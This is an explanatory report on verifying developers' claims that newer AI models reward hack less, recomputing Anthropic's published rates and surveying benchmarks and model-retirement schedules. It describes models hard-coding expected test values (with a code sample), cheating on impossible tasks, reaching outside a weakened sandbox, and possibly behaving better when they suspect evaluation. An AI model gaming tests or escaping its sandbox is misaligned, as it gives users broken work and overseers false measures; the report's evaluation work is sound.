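# Checking developer-reported reductions in reward hacking against earlier models

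## What a claimed reduction says and what must stay fixed to test it

An AI model is reward hacking when it meets the measured criterion of a task in a way that defeats the task's purpose. Many of the known cases come from programming, where the criterion is usually a set of automatic tests and the purpose is code that works. AI developers measure how often their models do this, and some publish the results in a system card, which reports a model's evaluations at release. A developer may report that its new model hacks some percentage less often than an older one. Customers, researchers and regulators have reason to want an outside check of that percentage.

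Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, contains a compact example of the behaviour. Anthropic asked an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to write a function that computes integrals, and supplied four tests. The fourth had a deliberate bug: it expected 0.152621 for an integral between 0 and 1 whose true value is about 0.8427. The model wrote a correct function, saw the fourth test fail, tried various changes, and then added a special case for that one integral:

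```python
if a == 0 and b == 1:
    return 0.152621
```

All four tests passed, but anyone who later used the function for that integral would get a wrong answer. Anthropic calls this hard-coding, and in this run the model did it despite an instruction in the request not to.

The word "reward" is a leftover from training. A model under evaluation receives no reward for its score, as METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out in a footnote, and researchers use the term for any kind of cheating on a task. (METR is a research organisation that tests AI models.)

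### Rates and reductions

A run is one attempt by one model at one task. The hack rate is the share of runs that a scorer labels as reward hacking, so it depends on which runs are included in the denominator. One common sign of hard-coding is that a solution passes every test the model could see but fails at least one hidden test, which is withheld from the model and run afterwards. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found this sign in 4.2% of Claude Sonnet 4's submissions in *EvilGenie*, a benchmark of programming problems that leave room for cheating. The same cases make up 8.7% of the submissions that passed all the visible tests.

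A claimed reduction involves two hack rates. The earlier model is the baseline and the newer one is the successor. Developers usually report the relative reduction:

relative reduction = 1 − (successor's hack rate ÷ baseline's hack rate)

If a baseline model hacks in 40% of runs and its successor in 20%, the relative reduction is 1 − 20/40, or 50%. Rates of 2% and 1% give the same relative reduction, but over a thousand runs the first change removes 200 hacks and the second removes 10. The second reduction is also a much less stable estimate. In a test with 100 runs per model, it is a difference of one hack, so changing one label can turn the 50% into 0% or 100%.

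Both situations exist among current models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports results from the AI security firm Gray Swan, which tested a range of models on the same 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A 50% reduction would therefore be a drop of 0.4 percentage points for a successor to GPT-6.2 Astra and 31.4 points for a successor to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

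In May 2025 Anthropic claimed that, on average across its reward hacking evaluations, Claude Opus 4 hard-coded 67% less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Claude Sonnet 4 hard-coded 69% less. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is the baseline of that claim, and the two newer models are the successors.

### The five components of a hack rate

A hack rate depends on the model, the harness (the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and turn limit), the prompt, the task set and the scorer. A comparison isolates the model's effect only if the other four stay the same. Anthropic's published rates for Claude Sonnet 3.7 range from 4% to 80%, depending on the tasks and the prompt.

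The choice of tasks can change a measured hacking rate more than a change of model does. METR found that an early version of OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on one of its task collections, HCAST, and more than 43 times as often on another, RE-Bench. METR suggested that the rates may differ because the model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, because those tasks may be harder, and because the two collections use different harnesses. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, so any pass implies a hack. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the altered tasks drawn from real software projects and 2.9% of those drawn from programming contests. Some of that gap may come from the harness, which was simpler for the contest problems.

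Prompts also affect hack rates, and the effect varies between models. Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of impossible contest problems from 92% to 1% by changing the instructions. The strictest version told the model to stop and explain if it found a test that contradicted the specification. The effect was much smaller in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), which gave seven AI agents data-modelling tasks with a planted shortcut, once with a plain prompt and once with a rule against invalid methods. The rule lowered the average hack rate by 6.2 percentage points, but GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3.

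Uneven effects of this kind also change the relative reduction between models. In the same experiment, GPT-5.4 hacked 21% less than Claude Opus 4.6 under the plain prompt (62.2% against 78.9%) and 48% less under the rule (37.8% against 73.3%). The models, harnesses, tasks and scorers were the same both times. A checker who holds the prompt fixed therefore gets a fair comparison of two models under that prompt, but may get a different percentage under another.

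The evidence on harnesses is more mixed. Zhong and colleagues let models end a run by flagging the task for human attention, and GPT-5's cheating on one set of impossible tasks dropped from 54% to 9%. The change also added an instruction, so the drop can't be attributed to the harness alone. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate across models from 33% to 38%. Prasad and colleagues tested the harness more directly. They had run the two Claude models and GPT-5.4 in their developers' own software and the other four models in a separate program, OpenCode. To separate the effect of the harness from that of the model, they reran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenCode. GPT-5.4 went from 50.9% to 58.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 71.1% to 67.0%, and neither shift was statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring for a checker who cannot get the developer's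 harness. But the shifts went in opposite directions. Taken at face value, they mean that GPT-5.4's rate was about 28% lower than Sonnet 4.6's in the developers' software but only about 13% lower in OpenCode. Noise could account for that, but a checker would still do better to run both models in one harness.

The scorer is the person or software that decides which runs count as hacks. It is often a judge, a second AI model with instructions on what to look for. The measured rate of hacking depends heavily on how those instructions define a hack. When Gabor and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge Claude Sonnet 4, it marked 4.5% of runs as strict reward hacking. The figure rose to 25.3% when they included heuristic solutions, which follow some structured approach but do not solve the problem in general. Human reviewers also have trouble deciding what counts as a hack. On one of METR's tasks, models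 often wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking but conceded that it was not clearly cheating.

A flawed scorer can still measure a relative reduction correctly. If it misses half the hacks of both models, a true fall from 40% to 20% is measured as a fall from 20% to 10%, which is still a 50% reduction. False alarms distort the result more, especially when hacking is rare. If they add five percentage points to both rates, the fall from 40% to 20% becomes 45% to 25%, a reduction of 44%, and a fall from 2% to 1% becomes 7% to 6%, a reduction of only 14%. If the scorer is better at spotting one model's style of cheating than the other's, the measured reduction can be too large or too small, even though the same scorer was used for both.

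### What a checker has to find out

Anyone who wants to test Anthropic's claim, or another like it, has these questions to answer:

1. Do the developer's published rates yield the percentage it announced?
2. Can anyone outside the company still run the baseline, which the developer will at some point retire?
3. Does the model name that worked last year still bring up the same model?
4. Which tasks can stand in for the developer's own, if those are secret?
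5. How should the checker run both models, and who or what should label the runs?
6. Did the developer use the same evaluation while it was training the successor?
7. What would the developer have to publish or provide for an outsider to repeat the measurement?

The second question is the most likely to end the check early, because without the baseline a checker can measure how often the successor hacks but cannot measure a reduction on any new task.

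### Three verdicts

A checker who says "the claim checks out" may have reproduced the developer's number, found that the direction of change holds on other tasks, or found that the reduction holds in ordinary use. None of these findings implies the next, and each requires a different kind of access.

| What the checker has | What the checker can conclude |
|---|---|
| The published rates only | Whether the percentage follows from them |
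| The successor only | How often it hacks on the checker's tasks |
| Both models, with the checker's own tasks | Whether the direction of change holds on those tasks |
| Both models, with the developer's tasks, prompts, harness and scorer | Whether the developer's number is reproducible |
| Records of everyday work with both models, scored the same way | Whether the reduction holds in that everyday work |

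Reproducing a number is straightforward when the materials are public. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an outside tester ran one of METR's tasks ten times with o3 and passed the transcripts to a judge. The judge marked all ten as hacks, in line with METR's original observation. That test involved one rate for one model, on a publicly available task. An outsider would need much more to reproduce Anthropic's 67% and 69%. Gabor and colleagues note that Anthropic has not openly released the problems or the tests, gives very few details about its classifiers (its name for the judges), and presents no data on their accuracy. Nobody outside the company can therefore reach the first verdict on this claim without Anthropic's help.

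Anyone who can run both models can reach the second verdict, and two groups have published evidence for it. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less on their impossible tasks than Claude Sonnet 3.7 did. This support is not fully independent, because one of the three authors works at Anthropic and the company provided computing resources. Opus 4.1 is also a later model than the Opus 4 in the claim. Gabor and colleagues, who used different tasks and a different scorer, found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 stood out for its hacking on well-specified problems and that the rate fell across Anthropic's later reasoning models. They caution that models hack less on problems they can solve, so a lower rate on a fixed benchmark may mean that the hacking has moved to harder problems instead of going away.

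A test on new tasks can confirm that reward hacking fell without confirming by how much. A checker who finds a 30% reduction has not refuted a claim of 67%, because the size of the reduction may depend on the tasks. If the checker finds no reduction, the improvement does not extend to those tasks, which a customer may care about more, but Anthropic may still have reported its own results accurately.

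Ordinary use is the hardest of the three to check, because evaluations of reward hacking concentrate on situations that provoke it. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, user testing did not detect that model's habit of returning expected test values, which was infrequent in normal usage and appeared largely after several failed attempts in particular kinds of agentic programming. One of the evaluations behind the 67% and 69% uses problems that Anthropic selected because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had tended to game them. A model that improved a great deal on such problems could have improved just as much in ordinary use, where the rate was already low, or barely at all. The checker could not settle this by testing the models, even on realistic tasks. It would take logs of real sessions, which the developer may hold, as may a company whose programmers used both models. The checker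 would also have to allow for changes in the work, because people tend to give harder jobs to a better model.

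## Recomputing the percentage from the published figures

Simple arithmetic is enough to check whether a developer's percentage follows from its own published rates. Anthropic's reported reductions of 67% and 69% both fit the table in the system card it published in May 2025. Anthropic corrected the table later that year, and the 67% for Claude Opus 4, which is still in the text, does not fit the corrected version.

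Anthropic has not published the calculation behind either percentage. The averages and reductions below were calculated from its published hack rates, and Anthropic has not confirmed them.

### The table and its correction

Anthropic gave six hack rates for each model, two from each of three evaluations. Two come from hack-prone programming tasks, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 had tended to game. Anthropic scored these with both a judge and hidden tests. Two more come from impossible tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic made these tasks unsolvable by, for example, planting a bug in a test or leaving out a dependency, and did not tell the model. It ran them once with little more than the request, and once with an anti-hack prompt that asked for a general solution, forbade hard-coding and told the model to report faulty tests. The last two rates come from two of Anthropic's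 training environments.

On September 2, 2025, Anthropic changed the impossible-task rates for both new models. All the other rates stayed the same, including all six for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

| Evaluation | Sonnet 3.7 (both editions) | Opus 4, May | Opus 4, September | Sonnet 4, May | Sonnet 4, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack-prone tasks, judge | 44% | 9% | 9% | 4% | 4% |
| Hack-prone tasks, hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 13% | 12% | 12% |
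| Impossible tasks, no added prompt | 78% | 47% | 51% | 45% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, anti-hack prompt | 80% | 5% | 19% | 10% | 7% |
| Training environment 1 | 54% | 15% | 15% | 13% | 13% |
| Training environment 2 | 4% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Average (calculated) | 47.2% | 15.2% | 18.2% | 14.3% | 14.8% |

Both editions have "May 2025" on the cover, but only the corrected one has a changelog on its second page. Anthropic had already published the new figures on August 5, in the addendum for its next model, Claude Opus 4.1, so for four weeks two of its public documents had different rates for the same models.

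In a footnote, Anthropic explains that the rates without the anti-hack prompt changed slightly because it used a larger sample. The 5% for Opus 4 with the anti-hack prompt was an error, and the correct figure was almost four times as high. Anthropic doesn't explain the error. It also doesn't say whether it reran Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the larger sample, so the successors' rates may now come from more runs than the baseline's.

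### How Anthropic probably arrived at 67% and 69%

The simplest method is to average each model's six rates and compare the averages. Every average divides by six, so the sums are enough. In May the six rates added up to 283 for Sonnet 3.7, 91 for Opus 4 and 86 for Sonnet 4:

Opus 4: 1 − 91 ÷ 283 = 67.8%

Sonnet 4: 1 − 86 ÷ 283 = 69.6%

Ordinary rounding would turn these into 68% and 70%. Anthropic may have dropped the decimals, or it may have calculated the reductions from more precise rates than it printed. A printed 9% can stand for anything between 8.5% and 9.5%. If every rate was rounded this way, the reduction could be anywhere from 66.4% to 69.2% for Opus 4 and from 68.2% to 71.0% for Sonnet 4. Both headline figures fall within those ranges.

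Other details also suggest this method. Anthropic printed a chart of "averaged reward hacking rates" beside the claim. In the August addendum, it wrote that Opus 4.1 had the same average rate as Opus 4, and the six rates for each model do add up to 109, although all six differ between the models. The main alternative is to calculate the reduction for each evaluation and then average the six. On the May figures, that gives 63.1% and 65.7%, which could match the published percentages only if nearly all the rounding went in the same direction.

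The corrected rates add up to 109 for Opus 4 and 89 for Sonnet 4:

Opus 4: 1 − 109 ÷ 283 = 61.5%

Sonnet 4: 1 − 89 ÷ 283 = 68.6%

Anthropic corrected the table but did not update the sentence above it. The corrected table supports the 69% reduction reported for Sonnet 4 but not the 67% reported for Opus 4. Anthropic's apparent method gives about 61% for Opus 4, and even the most favourable rounding gives only 62.9%.

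The correction affects the caption under the table more, because it reverses the comparison between the two models. In May, the anti-hack prompt appeared to cut Opus 4's rate from 47% to 5% and Sonnet 4's from 45% to 10%. Anthropic described these as improvements of "over 9×" and "4.5×", and suggested that Opus 4 might be the more steerable of the two. On the corrected rates, Opus 4 improves about 2.7 times (51% to 19%) and Sonnet 4 about 7.3 times (51% to 7%). A customer who chose Opus 4 because it seemed to follow such instructions better was therefore relying on incorrect figures. The September caption still has the old multiples and conclusion.

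Captions generally deserve less trust than the numbers they describe. In a caption in the August addendum, Anthropic names Sonnet 4 as the model least prone to hacking in every category, but in training environment 1 Sonnet 4 has a rate of 13% and Opus 4.1 has 10%.

### Six reductions behind one average

An average reduction of 61% could mean that hacking fell by about 61% everywhere. Here it didn't. These are the reductions against Sonnet 3.7 on the corrected rates, with the weight of each evaluation in the headline:

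| Evaluation | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Weight in the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack-prone tasks, judge | 80% | 91% | 16% |
| Hack-prone tasks, hidden tests | 43% | 48% | 8% |
| Impossible tasks, no added prompt | 35% | 35% | 28% |
| Impossible tasks, anti-hack prompt | 76% | 91% | 28% |
| Training environment 1 | 72% | 76% | 19% |
| Training environment 2 | 50% | 50% | 1% |

When a developer compares average rates, each evaluation is weighted in proportion to the baseline's hack rate on it. Sonnet 3.7 hacked in 78% and 80% of runs on the impossible tasks, so those tasks carry more than half the weight in the headline reduction. Training environment 2, where it hacked in only 4% of runs, has little weight. Averaging the six reductions instead weights each evaluation equally and, with the corrected rates, gives a reduction of 59.4% for Opus 4 and 65.1% for Sonnet 4.

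Both averages are valid, but the average of separate reductions is sensitive to small differences when rates are low. In training environment 2, Opus 4's rate of 2% is nominally a 50% reduction from 4%, but because the rates are rounded, the reduction could be anywhere from 29% to 67%. Opus 4.1's rate there is 3%, and that one-percentage-point difference halves its reduction to 25%. Mostly for that reason, this method gives Opus 4.1 an average reduction of 54.9% and Opus 4 one of 59.4%, although their average rates are identical. Comparing average rates is better for a table like this one, provided that readers can also see the separate rates. Despite the identical averages, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.1 might be somewhat more likely than Opus 4 to hack in deployment, because it did slightly worse on some evaluations.

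For the many readers who give the model a plain request with no warning against cheating, the row for impossible tasks with no added prompt will matter more than any average. The reduction there is 35% for both models, about half of what the headline suggests, and both still hacked in 51% of runs. Dropping the anti-hack row and averaging the other five rates lowers the reduction to 55.7% for Opus 4 and 59.6% for Sonnet 4.

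The two rows for the hack-prone tasks also disagree. They cover the same tasks and differ only in the scorer, but Opus 4's reduction is 80% according to the judge and 43% according to the hidden tests. The judge flagged Sonnet 3.7 far more often than the hidden tests did (44% against 23%) and flagged both newer models less often. The published rates fit two explanations. The hidden tests may be catching honest mistakes as well as hacks. If about 10.5 percentage points of both Sonnet 3.7's 23% and Opus 4's 13% were honest failures, the hidden tests would show an 80% reduction too. Alternatively, the judge, which Anthropic developed partly to catch the hard-coding it had seen in Sonnet 3.7, may have been worse at detecting the newer models' hacks.

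### What the rate is a share of

Anthropic does not define the denominator of its hidden-test rates. When Gabor and colleagues compared their own results with the system card for a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, they could not tell whether Anthropic had divided the number of suspected hacks (solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one) by all runs or only by the runs that passed the visible tests. Anthropic's description of the hidden tests in the Claude 4 card does not make this clear either.

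On EvilGenie's well-specified problems, Claude Sonnet 4's reward hacking rate is 4.2% of all its solutions, but 8.7% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, because only about 48% passed. A third of the suspected hacks were legitimate solutions that were too slow for a hidden test.

If changing the denominator doubled the rate for both models, the relative reduction would stay the same. But a newer model usually passes more tests, so dividing by passing runs raises its rate by less. Suppose that the 23% for Sonnet 3.7 and the 13% for Opus 4 are shares of all runs, and that Sonnet 3.7 passed the visible tests in 60% of runs and Opus 4 in 80%. (These pass rates are invented, because Anthropic has not published the real ones.) Dividing by passing runs would raise the hack rates to 38% and 16%, and the reduction would rise from 43% to 58% even though the models behaved the same way.

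Counting only passing runs also leaves out failed attempts to cheat. Gabor and colleagues found that most of Claude Sonnet 4's clear hard-coding on well-specified problems was in solutions that failed even the visible tests, because the model had hard-coded only a few of the answers. A judge that reads every solution can count those runs, so a judge's rate and a hidden-test rate for the same model may cover different runs.

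Developers can fix this by publishing counts. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's finding that GPT-5 hacked in 18 of 789 samples, or 2.3%. Readers can use those counts to calculate a margin of error, roughly 1.4% to 3.6%. Anthropic's table has no counts or margins of error, although Anthropic gave margins in the same card for how often its models answered harmful requests safely.

### The "65% less likely" claim

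On the day it released the two models, Anthropic also published a different percentage. In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that both were "65% less likely to engage in this behavior than Sonnet 3.7". News reports and sales material can easily mix this up with the 67% and 69%, but the claims differ in scope:

- The announcement has one figure for both models, and the system card has one for each.
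- The behaviour in the announcement is using "shortcuts or loopholes" to complete tasks. The sentence in the card is about hard-coding, which is narrower.
- The 65% applies only to agentic tasks that are particularly susceptible to shortcuts. The card's percentages are averages across all of Anthropic's reward hacking evaluations.
- The announcement has no table, task description or scorer for the 65%, so nobody can recompute it.

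The "65%" figure may come from the impossible tasks, the only ones in the table that Anthropic explicitly calls agentic. Averaging the two impossible-task rates from May gives a reduction of 67.1% for Opus 4 and 65.2% for Sonnet 4, both close to 65%. If so, the correction also affects the announcement, because the September rates give 55.7% and 63.3%. The match could also be a coincidence, so a checker should cite this origin only as a guess.

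The system card's wording is also loose. The sentence with the 67% and 69% refers to hard-coding, while the chart beside it refers to reward hacking. Anthropic says its judges look for both hard-coding and broader ways of gaming a task, so a checker who counted only hard-coded answers would be measuring something narrower.

### Later comparisons

Anthropic's later cards contain more comparisons of this kind, each with a complication. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic used a second version of its hack-prone tasks. According to Gabor and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 1% with both the judge and the hidden tests. Sonnet 4, the natural baseline, had 14% with the judge and 5% with the hidden tests, so the reduction is 93% with the judge and 80% with the hidden tests.

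Sonnet 4's figures show why comparisons across cards are unreliable. In the May card, the judge flagged 4% of the model's runs and the hidden tests flagged 12%. On the second version of the tasks, the judge's rate for nominally the same model was more than three times as high, and the hidden-test rate was less than half as high. Comparing Sonnet 4.5's 1% with Sonnet 3.7's 44% would give a reduction of 98%, but that number would be meaningless because the two models did different tasks.

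In April 2026, Anthropic published a card for Claude Mythos Preview. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the results, lists the model's rates on impossible tasks next to those of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Some tasks were programming problems, and others required operating a computer through its graphical interface.

| Impossible tasks | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Reduction (calculated) |
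|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, no added prompt | 45.0% | 37.5% | 17% |
| Programming, anti-hack prompt | 37.5% | 20.0% | 47% |
| Computer use, neutral prompt | 24.0% | 13.3% | 45% |
| Computer use, anti-hack prompt | 31.6% | 3.8% | 88% |

Mythos Preview hacked less in all four conditions, but a developer could truthfully report a reduction of 17% or 88% from this table, depending on the condition. The 88% figure is partly due to a high baseline, because Opus 4.6 hacked more often on the computer-use tasks when prompted not to.

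The four programming rates are also equal to 18/40, 15/40, 15/40 and 8/40, which suggests that each condition had 40 runs or a multiple of 40. If there were only 40, the difference without an added prompt would be 18 hacks against 15, which chance could easily produce. The same percentages would be much stronger evidence if they came from several hundred runs.

Anthropic's most recent comparison came with Claude Mythos 5.2, which it announced on November 9, 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The measure is related to reward hacking but is not a hard-coding rate. Anthropic put its models into a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and deliberately weakened it. Most of the more than 1,800 scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox. Anthropic then counted how often each model used credentials or files that lay outside. The results are in Help Net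 Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and the size of the improvement depends almost entirely on the baseline:

| Baseline | Baseline's rate | Reduction for Mythos 5.2, at 3.1% (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 92% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 85% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 6% |

Mythos 5.1 is the direct predecessor, so the 85% reduction fairly describes the upgrade. A customer who already uses Opus 5.5 would gain almost nothing on this measure, because the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is about four scenarios in 1,800.

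Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the fall from 21% to 3.1% could also come from the model recognising tests and behaving better in them, but it is impossible to tell how much from the rates alone.

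All of these comparisons are between Claude models. Outside measurements exist for other developers' models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports Gray Swan results, including a rate of 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. This rate is not a claimed reduction, but it could serve as the baseline for one if Gray Swan tests the next Grok on the same scenarios. The denominator needs checking here too. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% cannot be a share of the 25 scenarios, because 0.8% of 25 is a fifth of one scenario. Gray Swan presumably ran each scenario many times, and repeated runs of 25 scenarios are weaker evidence of a model's general behaviour than the same number of runs on different scenarios.

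### A checklist for reading a claimed reduction

1. Get the latest edition of the system card. Look for a changelog, and check whether cards for later models give different figures for the same evaluation.
2. Copy out the exact behaviour in the claim and compare it with what the scorer counted.
3. Note the baseline. If the table includes other earlier models, calculate the reduction against those as well.
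4. Recompute the headline by comparing the average rates, and then by averaging the separate reductions. Allow for half a unit of rounding in every printed rate before calling a mismatch an error.
5. Recompute any multiples and rankings in the captions.
6. Calculate the reduction for each evaluation, and pick out the one closest to the intended use, including its prompt.
7. Write down the successor's own hack rate next to the reduction. A model can hack 35% less than its predecessor and still hack in half of its runs.
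8. Find the number of runs and the denominator. If the developer gives neither, ask for the counts, and ask how it treated runs that failed the visible tests or ran out of time.
9. Confirm that both models faced the same version of the tasks and the same scorer. Don't combine rates from different cards unless the developer states that the evaluation is unchanged.

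## Obtaining the earlier model after it has been retired

Measuring a reduction on new tasks requires running the earlier model, although a percentage can be recomputed from a table alone. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 on February 19, 2026, and requests for it now fail. Some cloud companies served it for longer, and Amazon, which kept it longest among the big hosts, scheduled its end for November 13, 2026. Anyone testing the reported 67% and 69% reductions on new tasks today will probably need Anthropic's help.

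### From active to retired

Outsiders usually test a model through its developer's API, an interface that lets their software send it requests. The developer holds the weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), so it also decides when access ends. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* divides a model's life into four stages:

| Stage | Anthropic's definition | What a checker can do |
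|---|---|---|
| Active | Fully supported | Run any test and save the outputs |
| Legacy | No more updates, may be deprecated later | Run any test, but soon |
| Deprecated | Still works, has a retirement date | Run the baseline before that date |
| Retired | Requests fail | Look for a substitute |

The deprecation notice is a more reliable warning of retirement than the legacy stage, since none of the models on Anthropic's list was in that stage in early December 2026. Anthropic gives the notice at least 60 days before it retires a public model. It posts the notice online and emails customers who are actively using the model through its API, so a checker who last ran the baseline months ago may not get the email.

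In early 2026, Anthropic still defined a deprecated model as one that was closed to new customers, which is stricter than its current definition. Under that rule, a checker who had never used Sonnet 3.7 could no longer get access to it from October 28, 2025, almost four months before everyone else lost access.

### How long both models were available

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in late May 2025, so existing customers could run the baseline and both successors side by side for almost nine months, and new customers could do so for about five. Zhong et al. and Gabor et al. published their comparisons in 2025, while all three models were still available.

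Anthropic has since retired both successors too, as well as Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.5 is next. These are Anthropic's dates for its own API:

| Model | Deprecated | Retired | Notice (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | October 28, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 114 days |
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | April 14, 2026 | June 15, 2026 | 62 days |
| Opus 4.1 | June 5, 2026 | August 5, 2026 | 61 days |
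| Sonnet 4.5 | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 61 days |
| Opus 4.5 | November 23, 2026 | January 22, 2027 (scheduled) | 60 days |

Sonnet 3.7's long retirement notice now looks like an exception. Anthropic has since kept close to its 60-day minimum, which leaves little time for someone who still has to choose tasks, build a harness and fund the runs.

Anthropic's 2026 claims are easier to test. It has promised not to retire Opus 4.6, the baseline for Claude Mythos Preview, before February 5, 2027. The four models it compared with Claude Mythos 5.2 won't be retired until at least June 2027. For recent models, the earliest retirement date is one year after release, so when a successor comes out, a checker can work out how long both models are guaranteed to be available. Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1, 2026 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, which leaves almost ten months to compare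 them.

### OpenAI's and Google's schedules

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants. Previews, which are early versions of a model, may get only two weeks. OpenAI may also give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. Six months gives a checker much more time than Anthropic's 60 days, but OpenAI has not always given it. On October 14, 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, three months later. Someone complained in the title of a thread on OpenAI's community forum that this came "without required notice".

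OpenAI has also scheduled GPT-5 and o3 to shut down on December 11, 2026. Several published hack rates were measured on those two models, including GPT-5's 76% on the impossible software tasks and o3's ten out of ten runs in the LessWrong test. After that date, a checker who wants to repeat either measurement will have to ask OpenAI's sales team for dedicated capacity, which it sometimes sells for models that have been shut down.

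Google can retire preview models within months. According to Google's *Gemini deprecations*, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was available from November 18, 2025 to March 9, 2026. Its replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, came out on February 19, so outsiders would have had 18 days to test any claim by Google that the new model hacked less than the old one. For models that are still running, Google lists only the earliest possible shutdown date and announces the exact date later.

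A request for a retired model may succeed without reaching that model. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* lists a notice from December 1, 2026 about "automatic routing" for some Gemini models, including the 2.5 series. If that means Google will send requests for an old model name to a newer model, a checker could be comparing the successor with itself.

### Copies on other hosts

Some cloud companies that sell access to other developers' models set their own retirement dates. Anthropic's dates apply to the services it operates, including those on Microsoft Foundry. They do not apply to Amazon's model-hosting service, Bedrock, or to the Claude models that Google manages on Google Cloud.

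| Host | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 19, 2026 | June 15, 2026 | June 15, 2026 |
| Google Cloud | May 11, 2026 | Still listed in mid-October 2026 | Still listed in mid-October 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock (last announced date in any region) | November 13, 2026 | May 31, 2026 | October 14, 2026 |

Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* gives the Google Cloud date for Sonnet 3.7. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* already listed that model as retired there, and its successors, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, as deprecated. Six weeks later, Google Cloud still listed both successors as available. A checker may therefore still be able to measure how often they hack, but not how much less they hack than Sonnet 3.7. Google Cloud's list also included Sonnet 4.5, so the later comparison between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 may still be testable there.

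Bedrock offered the longest window for checking the original claim. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives dates by region, and the last two regions with Sonnet 3.7 were Mumbai and London. Sonnet 4 was also available in Mumbai until October 14, 2026. Going by those dates, a customer with access to both models could have compared them there almost eight months after Anthropic had retired Sonnet 3.7. By contrast, an earlier edition of AWS's *Model lifecycle* scheduled Opus 4's end on Bedrock two weeks before Anthropic's date.

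A host's first announcement isn't always final either. In October 2025, AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* told customers to move off Sonnet 3.7 before April 28, 2026, but the last regions were due to lose it more than six months after that date. Smaller hosts are worth checking too. *Cortex model deprecations for April 2026*, from the data-storage and analysis company Snowflake, shows that it planned to keep the model for two months after Anthropic retired it.

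AWS uses "Legacy" for a model that has an end date, which is closer to what Anthropic calls "deprecated". New customers can't use a Legacy model, existing customers may lose access after 15 days without activity, and the price may rise after three months. AWS promises to keep a model in Legacy for at least six months, but its table lists only 34 days for Sonnet 3.7 in Mumbai and London, possibly because the model had been in Legacy elsewhere for almost a year.

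Hosts may also become less useful as a fallback. For models launched on Bedrock from September 7, 2026, the notice period is either six months or 45 days, according to the current edition of AWS's *Model lifecycle*. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's own schedule there.

### Keeping the weights and giving access

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, including retired ones, for at least as long as the company exists, and to do the same for future models it uses heavily internally. Anthropic should therefore still be able to run Sonnet 3.7, so the reported reductions of 67% and 69% can in principle be tested.

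The promise does not let anyone else query the model. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers can no longer use retired models for comparative studies and hopes to make past models public again "at some point". It gives no date and offers no general access programme for researchers in the meantime.

The one exception is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chat app and, on request, through the API. Anthropic plans to grant requests for API access liberally, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. A checker would need the API, because a chat app is impractical for hundreds of automated runs. Anthropic chose Opus 3 mainly for its character and its popularity with users and researchers, and it has not committed to doing the same for other models. Sonnet 3.7, which is useful as a baseline because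 it tends to cheat, has no comparable arrangement.

Anthropic doesn't keep every model online, mainly because of cost. It says that the cost and complexity of serving models to the public rise roughly in line with the number of models, and that it needs the capacity for new ones. OpenAI's *Deprecations* attributes a batch of retirements in April 2026 to reliability and to making it easier for developers to choose a model. Both companies also describe newer models as safer, which suggests a security argument for retiring old ones. An old model has older safeguards, and someone has to guard it against misuse while it stays online.

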